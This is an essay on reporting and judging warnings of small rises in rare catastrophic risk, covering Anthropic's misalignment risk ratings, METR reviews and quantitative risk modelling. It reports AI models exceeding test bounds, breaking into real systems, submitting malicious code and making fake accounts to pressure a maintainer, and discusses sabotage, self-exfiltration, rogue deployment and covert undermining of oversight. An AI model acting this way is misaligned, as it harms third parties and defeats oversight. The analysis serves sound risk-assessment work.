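# Reporting small increases in the risk of rare catastrophes, and judging the warnings afterwards

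## Why a warning of a small increase is seldom proved right

A warning can be correct and important even if the event it describes will probably not happen. A seismologist may find that a large earthquake has become several times more likely this week and still put the chance below one percent. An epidemiologist may judge that a new virus has a small chance of causing a pandemic. AI developers, and the evaluators who test AI systems for dangerous abilities, now publish similar judgements about catastrophes that AI might cause.

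A warning of a small increase in the risk of a rare catastrophe is hard to check. People usually test a warning by waiting to see whether the event happens, but they learn very little by waiting when the event is rare.

### Terms and a running example

Suppose an evaluator estimates the chance of some defined catastrophe at 0.1% a year, then raises the estimate to 0.3% after new tests. The absolute increase is the new probability minus the old one, here 0.2 percentage points a year. The relative increase is the new probability divided by the old one, here threefold. Seismologists call this ratio the probability gain. Readers need both numbers, because a threefold rise from 10% would justify far more action than the same rise from one in a billion, which would rarely justify any.

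An evaluator who publishes the 0.3% figure is giving a probabilistic warning, which is an estimate of the chance that an event will happen in a given period. Someone who raises a categorical alarm predicts the event without giving a probability, so the alarm is false if the event doesn't happen. The same outcome doesn't make the evaluator's warning false, because the evaluator said from the start that the event probably wouldn't happen.

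If an evaluator correctly estimates the risk at 0.3% a year and it stays constant, the chance of a decade without the catastrophe is 0.997^10, or about 97%. The chance of a century without it is about 74%, and it takes about 231 years for the catastrophe to become more likely than not to have happened.

The evaluator would like vindication, meaning events that show doubters that the warning was sound. This may not happen, for several unrelated reasons.

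### How vindication fails

The most obvious reason is that the catastrophe usually does not occur. A decade without one is even slight evidence against the warning. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe is about 99% under the old estimate of 0.1% a year, and about 97% under the new estimate of 0.3%. Someone who initially found the two estimates equally plausible should therefore lower their probability for the higher one from 50% to 49.5% after such a decade. In practice, audiences may lose far more trust in the warning than this calculation justifies.

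A warning is even less likely to be proved right if people act on it, because their actions may prevent the disaster. In Marginal Revolution's *The Prophet's Paradox* (2025), the economist Alex Tabarrok writes that "the more the prophet is believed beforehand, the less they are credited afterward." A critic of his work had cited the 1980s warnings about ozone depletion and skin cancer as a predicted disaster that never came. One reason it never came was the Montreal Protocol, the treaty under which governments cut the substances that were destroying the ozone layer. The German virologist Christian Drosten met the same reaction in the spring of 2020. Germany had begun testing for COVID-19 early and widely, the epidemic had slowed, and intensive care units were half empty. The health news site CodeBlue quoted Drosten complaining that people were now claiming the country had overreacted, which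 he called the "prevention paradox".

Epidemiologists already used the name "prevention paradox" for something else. Geoffrey Rose gave it in 1981 to the observation that a preventive measure can bring a large benefit to a population while offering little to each person who takes part. Similarly, a precaution that removed the whole 0.3% risk would avert a catastrophe in about three years out of every thousand and make no noticeable difference in the other 997. The evaluator's critics therefore cannot infer from a year without a catastrophe that the precaution was needless, and the evaluator cannot claim that year as a success, since there would very probably have been no catastrophe anyway.

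Disputes of this sort can continue long after the date has passed. Governments and companies feared that computers that stored years as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000 (the Y2K problem). Because this warning predicted widespread trouble on a fixed day, it should have been far easier to judge than a warning of 0.3% a year. Only minor faults occurred, and Quiggin recalled in *Y2K* that "everyone claimed victory". The United States had spent an estimated $100 billion on preparations. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, defended the spending as necessary given what the committee had learned in 1998 and early 1999. Quiggin's *The Y2K scare* (2005) concluded that most of the hundreds of billions of dollars spent worldwide had been unproductive or at least misdirected.

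The lack of disruption in well-prepared countries could not show which view was right, because both sides expected it. Countries that had prepared less were a better test. Sceptics pointed to places such as South Korea and Russia, according to The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax*, and the Senate committee found the low level of disruption abroad "somewhat surprising". The committee's explanation was that countries had done more repairs in the last two months of 1999 than it had realised, and that their contingency plans had worked better than it had expected. This may well be true, but the committee said it only after the fact. Tests of embedded chips, the ones built into equipment, are probably better evidence, because they showed before the deadline that this part of the warning was too high. In late 1998 and early 1999, analysts had projected that 2 to 3% of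 these chips would fail. Tests in the last quarter of 1999 suggested a rate of 0.001%, at least two thousand times lower.

A catastrophe in the first year after the warning would not prove the evaluator right, although newspapers would say it did. It could also have happened if the old estimate of 0.1% a year was correct. Because it is only three times as probable under the new estimate, it multiplies the odds in favour of that estimate by three. Someone who gave the two estimates even odds would now give the higher one a 75% chance. Someone who gave the higher one a 10% chance would move to 25%, and could still reasonably think the old estimate was the better of the two.

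Some catastrophes would leave nobody to check whether the warning was right. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argued that this also distorts estimates of risk, because observers can only find themselves in a history without a fatal event and so will systematically underestimate how often such events occur. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) disputes this conclusion with a simple model in which each generation faces some chance of a supervolcanic eruption, and each eruption has some chance of ending life on Earth. An observer many generations later counts the eruptions in the geological record, none of which was fatal. Thomas grants that, given survival, the true rate is probably higher than the count suggests. But surviving so long is itself evidence that eruptions are rare, and in the model the two effects cancel. If every eruption would be fatal, a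 long record without eruptions supports a rate near zero, much as a thousand tails in a row would support the view that a coin hardly ever lands heads.

If Thomas is right, ten years without a catastrophe count slightly against a warning of extinction, exactly as much as they would against any other warning. Either way, people's confidence in the warning can fall a little while they survive, but it can't rise if the warning comes true, because nobody will be left.

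### When a catastrophe makes a careless alarmist look wise

The opposite error is just as easy to make. One catastrophe favours a forecast of 0.3% over one of 0.1% by a factor of three, but it also favours a rival's forecast of 30% over the evaluator's 0.3% by a factor of a hundred. People who look only at the year of the disaster will conclude that the rival was the better forecaster.

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, demonstrated the effect by simulating 10,000 random outcomes, each of them partly predictable. An honest forecaster knew everything that could be known in advance and predicted accordingly. An "extremist" had the same information but deliberately added a large constant to every prediction. Over all the outcomes, the honest forecaster's mean squared error was 0.67 and the extremist's was 6.96. The researchers then kept only roughly the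 highest 5% of outcomes, as the public does when it discusses forecasts only after a crash or a storm. On those cases, the same predictions gave the extremist the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12.

Forecasters have a reason to exaggerate the risk of an extreme event. According to *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023), nobody examines the forecast if the event does not happen, so the exaggeration goes unnoticed, and if the event does happen, the forecaster gets the credit. Some specialists also judge forecasts this way. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes* (2026) cites two recent studies that scored forecasts only on occasions when an extreme had occurred. This practice can also lead people to trust the wrong forecasters. *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (Denrell and Fang, 2010) used a formal model, two laboratory experiments and the *Wall Street Journal*'s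 survey of economic forecasters to show that a correct prediction of an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. Because extremes are rare, careful forecasters seldom predict them, while those who overreact to weak signals predict them often and so make up a large share of the people who get one right.

Iben Browning, a business consultant with a doctorate in zoology who sold long-range climate forecasts, became known for predicting an earthquake he had not really predicted. He claimed to have forecast the Loma Prieta earthquake, which struck near San Francisco in October 1989. Weathers (1991), in *How the media covered the “earthquake”*, recounts that a Memphis newspaper introduced him as the scientist who had "correctly predicted" it. Spence, Herrmann and colleagues (1993), in *Responses to Iben Browning's Prediction of a 1990 New Madrid, Missouri, Earthquake*, checked a transcript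 of the talk behind the claim. Browning had told his audience to expect, around 16 October, probably several earthquakes of magnitude 6 or more "around the world", and perhaps a volcano or two, but he had named no place. About 110 earthquakes above magnitude 6 occur each year, roughly two a week.

Because of this record, many people took his next forecast seriously. He gave a 50% chance of a damaging earthquake around New Madrid, Missouri, within two days of 2–3 December 1990. Seismologists put the chance of a magnitude 7 earthquake there in any given two-day period at about 1 in 60,000. David Stewart, a geophysicist who promoted the forecast, told a reporter that "you can't ignore the batting record". Missouri homeowners paid nearly $22 million for extra earthquake insurance, and school closures kept up to 40,000 of the state's pupils at home on 3 December, but the earthquake did not happen.

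A quiet day does not strictly refute a forecast of 50%. But Stewart had also written that Browning was "virtually 100% certain" of a major earthquake somewhere between 30 and 60 degrees north on or about that date, and the world catalogue for 25 November to 10 December lists none as large as magnitude 6 at any latitude. That claim was close to a categorical alarm and failed within days, whereas a bad estimate of 0.3% a year could go unrefuted for a lifetime.

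### The boy who cried "5% chance of wolf"

*The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* (Kat Woods, later Spartz, 2022) retells Aesop's fable with a boy who is not lying. He hears something in the bushes and shouts that there is a 5% chance of a wolf. The villagers come running, find nothing and call him an alarmist. The next day he hears rustling and shouts the same thing, and only some of them come. On the third day nobody comes, and a wolf eats them all. Woods concludes that people should expect many warnings before an improbable catastrophe, and should not treat the uneventful ones as strong evidence that it will not happen.

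If the boy is right that the chance of a wolf is 5% each time, two warnings in a row will come to nothing about 90% of the time, and it takes fourteen warnings before at least one wolf is more likely than not. But the villagers can't tell whether his number is right. A nervous boy who shouted "5%" when the true chance was one in a hundred thousand would almost certainly also have two false alarms after two warnings. Katja Grace, in *How much should the ideal person cry wolf*, defends warnings of unlikely dangers but acknowledges that a society that forgives every unfulfilled warning gives the alarmist "plausible deniability for arbitrarily many alarms".

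Michael Plant, a reader of the parable, distinguished two things the boy might be doing. He might announce each day a 5% chance that the wolf will come that evening, or he might shout that there is a wolf whenever he thinks the chance is at least 5%. In the second case he is raising categorical alarms, and if the chance is usually near 5%, about nineteen in twenty will be false. Plant compared them to car alarms, which everyone ignores. He added that estimates of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster, seem to concern a wolf that appears "at some point", with nobody claiming that it is already in the village.

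That remark is also ambiguous, because the boy could mean a fresh 5% risk every night or a single 5% risk over a longer period, such as a season. If he means 5% every night, sixty quiet nights in a row had less than a 5% chance of happening, and the villagers have good reason to think his number is too high. If he means a single risk over the season, he has repeated one warning sixty times, and the quiet nights are what he told them to expect. The villagers cannot judge his warnings until they know which he meant. The evaluator's 0.3% is clearer because it applies to a stated period of one year, so someone who reads it in twelve monthly bulletins has still read only one forecast.

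Specifying a period and a number still leaves open how someone who finds a small increase in a rare risk should report it, and how everyone else should judge that report when, as is likely, nothing happens.

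## How AI developers and evaluators report rising risk

The evaluator in the running example publishes a number for the risk and the time period it covers, but AI developers rarely publish either. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has rated the danger from its own models several times since October 2025, always in words. In August 2026 it raised one of these ratings from "very low" to "low". It is hard to tell from the documents how large the increase was, or even whether Anthropic thought the models had become more dangerous.

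### What Anthropic was rating

The first rating appeared in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which mainly concerned Claude Opus 4. The report found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would act on their own in misaligned ways and so contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. A model is misaligned, roughly, when it behaves in ways that a fully informed and reasonable person would find clearly objectionable. The report considered nine routes to such a catastrophe, including a model quietly doing poor work on safety research, planting flaws in code to help a later model, or copying itself out of the company's control. None of these is a catastrophe in itself, but each might contribute to one much later.

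Anthropic kept the rating in February 2026. Its report on Claude Opus 4.6 called the risk "very low but not negligible", according to NDTV, and its first full *Risk Report*, published the same month, also used "very low". In April the company assessed Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model, in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). The revised version of that update kept the same level but plainly reported a rise, calling the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic added that it would have to speed up its work on mitigations to keep risks low.

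In June the published risk level changed although the assessment had not. The system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the technical document released with those models, described the risk as "low" in its summary and "very low" in the body. Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary on 25 June. A reader who saw only the two versions of the summary could have thought the risk had gone up a level and come down again.

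Anthropic's second *Risk Report* (August 2026) rated the risk "low". The company had renamed the category from "sabotage" to "misalignment in high-stakes settings" and dropped one of the nine routes, which concerned leaks that harm the developer. The most capable models under review were now Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. The ratings of October 2025 and August 2026 therefore measure similar but not identical risks.

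Both ratings concern models that existed when Anthropic made the ratings. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reported one Anthropic researcher's much more alarming personal estimate, which was for AI in general. Someone could hold that estimate and still agree that the models of July 2026 posed a low risk.

### How the August report divides the risk

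Anthropic defined the risk as the total catastrophic harm expected from misaligned behaviour with safeguards in place. Expected harm is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, so the rating could rise because a disaster had become more likely or would be worse. The evaluator's 0.3% measures only the likelihood.

Anthropic treated misalignment that somebody engineers on purpose as a separate matter, and argued that its eight remaining routes to disaster were a sufficient list. It then divided what was left into three parts. The first is misalignment that it already knows about. The second is unknown misalignment that would appear across a broad range of situations ("pervasive"), and the third is unknown misalignment that would appear only in particular situations, which tests could miss ("context-dependent"). For each part,

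risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm that nobody prevents.

The report argues for the following values:

| Kind of misalignment | Likelihood or expected harm | Would Anthropic prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Expected harm is low | Likely |

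Anthropic was not very confident that it could contain pervasive misalignment, so its reassurance about that risk depends mostly on the claim that such misalignment very probably does not exist. That claim depends on the models being unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine oversight without leaving evidence. If they had them, the company's failure to find severe misalignment would be much weaker evidence that there was none. Anthropic acknowledged that many of its other claims would then fail too.

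The formula can't be calculated because its terms are given in words. A 10% chance of misalignment multiplied by a 10% chance of failing to contain it is 1%, but "very unlikely" can't be multiplied by "somewhat likely". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), accepted the formula as an accounting identity but doubted that anyone could measure its inputs. He also didn't think that "very low", "low" and "medium" had strict definitions, which made the conclusion "kind of vibey". In the running example, a rise from 0.1% to 0.3% a year might move a risk from "very low" to "low" or leave it at either level. Readers can't tell from Anthropic's change of rating how much the risk rose, in absolute or relative terms.

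There is also a problem with how the risks add up, as Mowshowitz pointed out. Anthropic rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low". A total can't be smaller than one of its parts, so if "low" means the same thing throughout, the overall risk was at least "low", whatever the other claims showed. The only obvious reply is that the overall rating was meant to exclude engineered misalignment.

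### Why "very low" became "low"

Anthropic attributed the change to "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations". Mowshowitz and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* both quote its statement that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". But Anthropic chose "low" out of caution because it had become less certain.

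The report described the situation on 15 July and was published on 14 August. Two disclosures came between those dates. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found a fourth such incident later in August.

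The other disclosure came on 4 August from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In July it had given Mythos 5 a hacking exercise, with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) recounts that in nine of the 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. The institute's October follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, describes how the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported that no harm resulted.

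These incidents were not catastrophes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed them on poor operational security and two faults that earlier system cards had already described: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic raised the rating in the August report before it had reviewed the transcripts of the UK runs, which were some of the most relevant evidence. That is reasonable if the alternative is to leave a reassuring rating in place for months.

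The Next Web concluded that the change reflected "uncertainty, not new evidence". I think that distinction is too sharp, because evidence that an argument may be flawed is also evidence about the risk.

Suppose the evaluator in the running example still thinks the argument for 0.1% a year is probably sound, but now sees a 10% chance that it contains a serious mistake, in which case the risk would be 2.1%. The overall estimate becomes 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2.1%, or 0.3%, which is triple the earlier figure even though the evaluator's best argument still supports 0.1%. Doubt can be a good reason to raise a rating, but readers would need to know how much doubt there was.

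Anthropic asked Mythos 5 to review the draft, gave it access to internal messages and documents, and published the review. According to The Next Web, the model noted its own conflict of interest and wrote that the higher rating "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. It also found one section "more reassuring than the full record supports". Mowshowitz thought that a rating of "very low" would have been misleading at best and was inclined to say "medium".

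Anthropic changed another rating retrospectively. In February it had rated the risk from chemical and biological weapons "very low". It later discovered a long-standing gap in its safeguards that the February report had not considered, and in August it reassessed the February risk as "low". It thought the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, but the discovery made it think that other unknown problems were more likely. The difference between the August ratings and those first published in February therefore includes a correction as well as any real change.

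### What METR accepted and disputed

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's reports since the pilot. It has mostly agreed with Anthropic's conclusions, but its opinion of the supporting evidence has varied a good deal.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with the pilot's rating. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might do a significant amount of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the tests would not reveal. METR considered this unlikely and lowered its confidence only slightly. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and seventeen minor ones. The final version listed three and nine, partly because Anthropic had revised its report in response. METR rated the risk "low" in its summary but "very low" in its detailed conclusions. Nobody seems to have objected to the inconsistency in 2025, but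 the difference between those two ratings made headlines ten months later.

For the pilot, METR saw an unredacted draft, interviewed employees and received answers to a list of questions, which it could not publish. It judged the redactions in the public version reasonable. METR (2026) also saw an unredacted version of the Opus 4.6 report.

The review of the August rating drew on much less evidence. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact any part. The reviewers disclosed that it redacted nothing, and that they made minor changes after its comments but did not change their conclusions. This disclosure is useful, but a veto can still distort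 the public record, because readers would normally see only the reviews that a company allowed to be published.

### The rating that November overtook

METR was more critical of Anthropic's assessment of automated research. The worry is that AI systems could take over research and development, including that of AI itself, and make progress too fast for anyone to manage safely. In February Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from this as "very low". METR agreed with the rating but found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support it. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of its staff, and had counted a missing answer as a "no" when summarising the results. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the rating based on the report alone, but agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6.

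By August the rating was "low". Anthropic had also set a threshold for this risk, a doubling of the pace of AI progress from its pace before AI began to speed up the work. It intended the threshold as an early warning and did not regard crossing it as proof that the danger had arrived. The company reported that its research had become significantly faster but had not yet reached the threshold. It was less confident of this than before because its most concrete tests had become too easy to measure further improvement.

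METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, cast doubt on the judgement about the threshold less than three months after it was made. The review agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold by then. METR had much greater access this time, including to a private version of the report and extensive other data. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on what was missing. In a companion assessment published the same day, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative,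 saying it could help other developers to speed up.

Five days later, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Anthropic did not concede METR's point about July by announcing this. Neither organisation withdrew the "low" rating, which is consistent with the announcement because an early warning should come while the risk is still low.

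### How the press reported the August change

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) accurately reported that the risks of the most serious harms were still low, but not as low as in the previous report. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) instead described two risk categories: catastrophic harms, such as biological weapons, and "smaller hazards", in which a model tampers with an organisation's systems or decisions. It reported that the rating for the second category had gone up.

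Anthropic describes such tampering, but only where it raises the risk of significantly harmful outcomes later, for instance by corrupting the results of safety research. SiliconANGLE mentioned the tampering but not the catastrophe it could lead to, so a reader would have concluded that Anthropic was now slightly more worried about a minor problem. Three days later, SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) repeated the description, along with SiliconANGLE's mistaken statement that Anthropic had disclosed its own incidents in June.

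OECD's AI-generated summary, *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), was too alarming. It stated that Anthropic was withholding Model 2 because of increased concern about risk, but Anthropic had told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it does not intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a close reading of the document on the security blog rud.is, stated that the rating for automated research "stays" at low, although METR's review gives the February rating as "very low".

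The Next Web referred to "the misalignment number", but Anthropic had not published one. If Anthropic had published its earlier estimate and its new, higher one, each as the probability of a defined catastrophe within a defined period, journalists could still have misreported the figures, but readers could have checked the coverage against them.

### Thresholds and findings that developers "cannot rule out"

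OpenAI and Google DeepMind have mainly reported what their models can do, without giving the probability of a catastrophe. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defined two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the "High" level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one at the "Critical" level could open new ones. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework similarly defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without precautions. The company runs early-warning tests meant to alert it before a model reaches one of these levels.

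Thresholds can help developers decide in advance when to act, but they are a poor way to report small increases in risk. A model may become considerably more dangerous without reaching the next threshold, leaving the developer with nothing to announce. If a model is already just below a threshold, a slight improvement in its capabilities can trigger major restrictions.

Developers often can't tell whether a model has reached a threshold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review by a large international group of experts, notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Mowshowitz, in *AI #181* (2026), wrote that OpenAI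 had classified Astra as Critical. The two descriptions are compatible if a company treats a model as Critical whenever it can't show otherwise, but "classified as Critical" sounds as if tests had found critical capabilities rather than failed to rule them out.

Developers can also say they "cannot rule out" a dangerous ability whether they think the chance that a model has it is 5% or 60%. They will use the phrase more often as their tests become less informative, even if their models stay the same. Taking precautions when a danger cannot be ruled out is a sensible rule, since the developer bears the burden of showing that precautions are unnecessary. But readers can learn little from the phrase about how much the risk has risen.

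Companies can also move the thresholds. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them, and now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic acknowledged that its models might give such people significant help, but judged that the models did not meet the new definition. Mowshowitz accepted that a company must sometimes be able to relax its rules, because otherwise it would never dare to make strict ones. But he wanted it to be much harder to change a threshold when a model is about to cross it. A reader who sees only the yes-or-no results can't tell whether a model stayed below a threshold because it was safe or because the developer had raised it.

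### Reports by outside evaluators

METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 assessed companies as well as models. It covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March, and examined whether AI agents inside those companies had the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm deliberately. According to the summary in URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), METR found that agents plausibly had all three for starting a minimal "rogue deployment", running without the company's permission or control. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public report, according to posts collected in backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. Because the report covers four companies over a fixed window, METR can repeat the exercise and compare the results, although "plausibly", like "low", is not a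 probability.

The UK institute's incident reports include numbers, such as Mythos 5 taking unauthorised actions in nine of 43 runs, or about 21%. That rate comes from one exercise, with the model's safeguards off and internet access on, so it doesn't measure the chance of a catastrophe in ordinary use. However, other testers can repeat the exercise with a newer model to see whether the rate has risen or fallen, which they can't do with a change from "very low" to "low".

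## Estimating the increase and deciding whether to warn

Evaluators can count nine runs out of 43, but they can't measure the yearly chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. They have to estimate that chance, partly from tests and partly from judgement about things the tests leave out, such as how many people would misuse a model. Whether the estimate justifies a warning depends on what people could do about the risk and the downsides of doing it.

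### Event, period and baseline

The evaluator should define the event and the period first, because both affect how large the increase looks. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a panel of AI experts estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance at 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and at 1% and 10% if it is rapid. By these estimates, rapid rather than slow progress makes the catastrophe about twelve times as likely by 2030 but only five times as likely by 2100, while the absolute increase grows from less than one percentage point to eight.

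The baseline needs the same care, because researchers use the word differently. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, start from the risk that would exist if attackers made little or no use of AI. They acknowledge that this doesn't work for loss of control over an AI system, a risk that would not exist without AI. The evaluator in the running example starts from last year's estimate, which already includes last year's AI. A threefold increase over one baseline can't be compared with a threefold increase over the other. The evaluator also has to say whether the estimates assume current safeguards stay in place.

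### A chain in which one factor triples

Murray and colleagues, who work at the risk-management organisation SaferAI, break a risk into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt gets through every necessary step, and the harm if it does. Suppose the evaluator's catastrophe is a cyberattack that blacks out a large country for more than a week. With invented numbers, and with each probability assuming that the earlier steps have succeeded, the chain might look like this:

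| Factor | Old estimate | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts per year | 10 | 10 |
| Attackers get into the grid operator's office network | 10% | 10% |
| They get from there into the control systems | 2% | 6% |
| They cause a blackout of more than a week | 5% | 5% |
| Expected catastrophes per year | 0.001 | 0.003 |

For numbers this small, the expected number of catastrophes is practically the same as the probability of at least one. The risk has therefore risen from 0.1% to 0.3% a year, entirely because the third factor changed.

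The evaluator might raise the estimate from 2% to 6% as follows. This step succeeds 1% of the time if the model can't guide attackers through a control network, and 11% of the time if it can. The evaluator initially puts the chance that the model has this ability at 10%, so the average chance of success is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 11%, or 2%. The model then passes a test that it would be nine times as likely to pass if it had the ability. This raises the chance that it has the ability to 50%, and the average chance of success to 6%. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends Bayesian updating of this kind to combine expert judgement with new test results.

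The other factors may change too. If the model also attracts enough new attackers to double the number of attempts, the risk rises sixfold. An evaluator who ran only the one test would miss this.

It is also hard to know how finely to divide the chain. Murray and colleagues found that narrow steps are easier to estimate and to match with particular tests. But a detailed chain will miss some ways an attack could succeed, and experts may imagine different attacks when they estimate different steps. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith estimated the risk of an AI catastrophe from a series of premises. He warned that people are often reluctant to call any premise nearly certain, so adding premises tends to lower the result. For example, ten premises at 90% each give 35%, while ten at 99% give 90%. But with too few premises, people may overlook how many things have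 to go wrong together. Carlsmith also treated his result as a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen without every premise being true.

### Asking experts about very small probabilities

Experts supply many of the numbers in these chains. Murray and colleagues have experts make their estimates alone, discuss them as a group and then revise them. For each factor, the experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two. For example, they estimate how likely a criminal group would be to develop a certain type of malware if a given task were the hardest the model could solve. A computer then repeatedly draws a value for each factor and multiplies the values to produce a range for the whole chain.

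The companion paper by Barrett and colleagues, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), applied the method to nine types of cyberattack. Nine cybersecurity experts helped estimate the effect of AI, and language models provided further estimates. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, the researchers tied these estimates mainly to two benchmarks of hacking ability. A benchmark is of little use for such estimates once models can solve nearly all of it, as happened with Anthropic's tests of automated research.

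To check their baseline figures, Murray and colleagues sent one expert reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified. The reviewer objected to all three. This suggests that experts can catch bad numbers about cyberattacks, which are common, but it is much weaker evidence that they could do so for an unprecedented event.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated the chance that a lone attacker would cause an epidemic at 0.15% a year, rising to 1.0% if future AI systems passed two thresholds for helping such attackers and nobody added further safeguards. The 90% ranges were 0.02% to 1.4% before the change and 0.15% to 13% after it. The overlap between these ranges doesn't imply that the increase might be zero, because the two estimates share some of their most uncertain factors, such as the chance that an outbreak would spread.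 If one estimate is too high, the other probably is too. An evaluator should therefore give a range for the increase itself as well as for the old and new levels.

An extra difficulty is that people usually treat very small probabilities as zero but overweight them once someone asks about them, as the Forecasting Research Institute noted in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*. The institute surveyed college graduates alongside its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), and their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 2%. It then asked again, this time giving examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and having people fill in the blank in "1 in X". The median answer was 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower.

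Specialists who already had an opinion would probably be harder to sway, but the survey did not test them. An evaluator who changed the question's format from one year to the next could find a huge increase that had nothing to do with AI. It would be safer to ask the same people for both the old and the new probability, in the same format and in one sitting. Training may not help much, since *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022), co-written by Philip Tetlock, a psychologist best known for studying skilled forecasters, acknowledges that it is unclear how far training improves judgements of rare, high-impact events.

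### Whether the risk rose or only the estimate

A higher estimate can mean that the world has become more dangerous, or that it was always more dangerous than the evaluator thought. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gave a 0.3% chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. Most participants didn't expect AI to do this until after 2030, but the institute and its partner SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model already could.

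An expert who stood by both numbers should have raised their estimate most of the way from 0.3% to 1.5% on hearing this. The reason for the increase is that the experts had been wrong about what existing models could do, not that the danger grew fivefold that day.

The evaluator can separate a real rise in risk from the correction of an old mistake by estimating last year's risk again, using what is known now. Suppose the published estimate was 0.1% last year and is 0.3% this year, and the new estimate of last year's risk is 0.25%. Then 0.15 percentage points of the apparent 0.2-point increase correct the old mistake, and only 0.05 are a real rise in risk. Anthropic did this in words rather than numbers in August, when it reassessed its February rating for chemical and biological weapons.

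Doubt can also raise an estimate, as it raised Anthropic's misalignment rating in August, and it matters most when the estimate is tiny. A calculated risk of one in a billion is little comfort if there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument behind it is flawed, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg argued in *Probing the Improbable* (2008). An evaluator who was sure of 0.1%, and now thinks 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% equally plausible, should use the average, which is 0.37%. That is nearly four times the original estimate, even though the middle value is still 0.1%, because a small estimate can be too low by much more than it can be too high.

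### The reference-class objection

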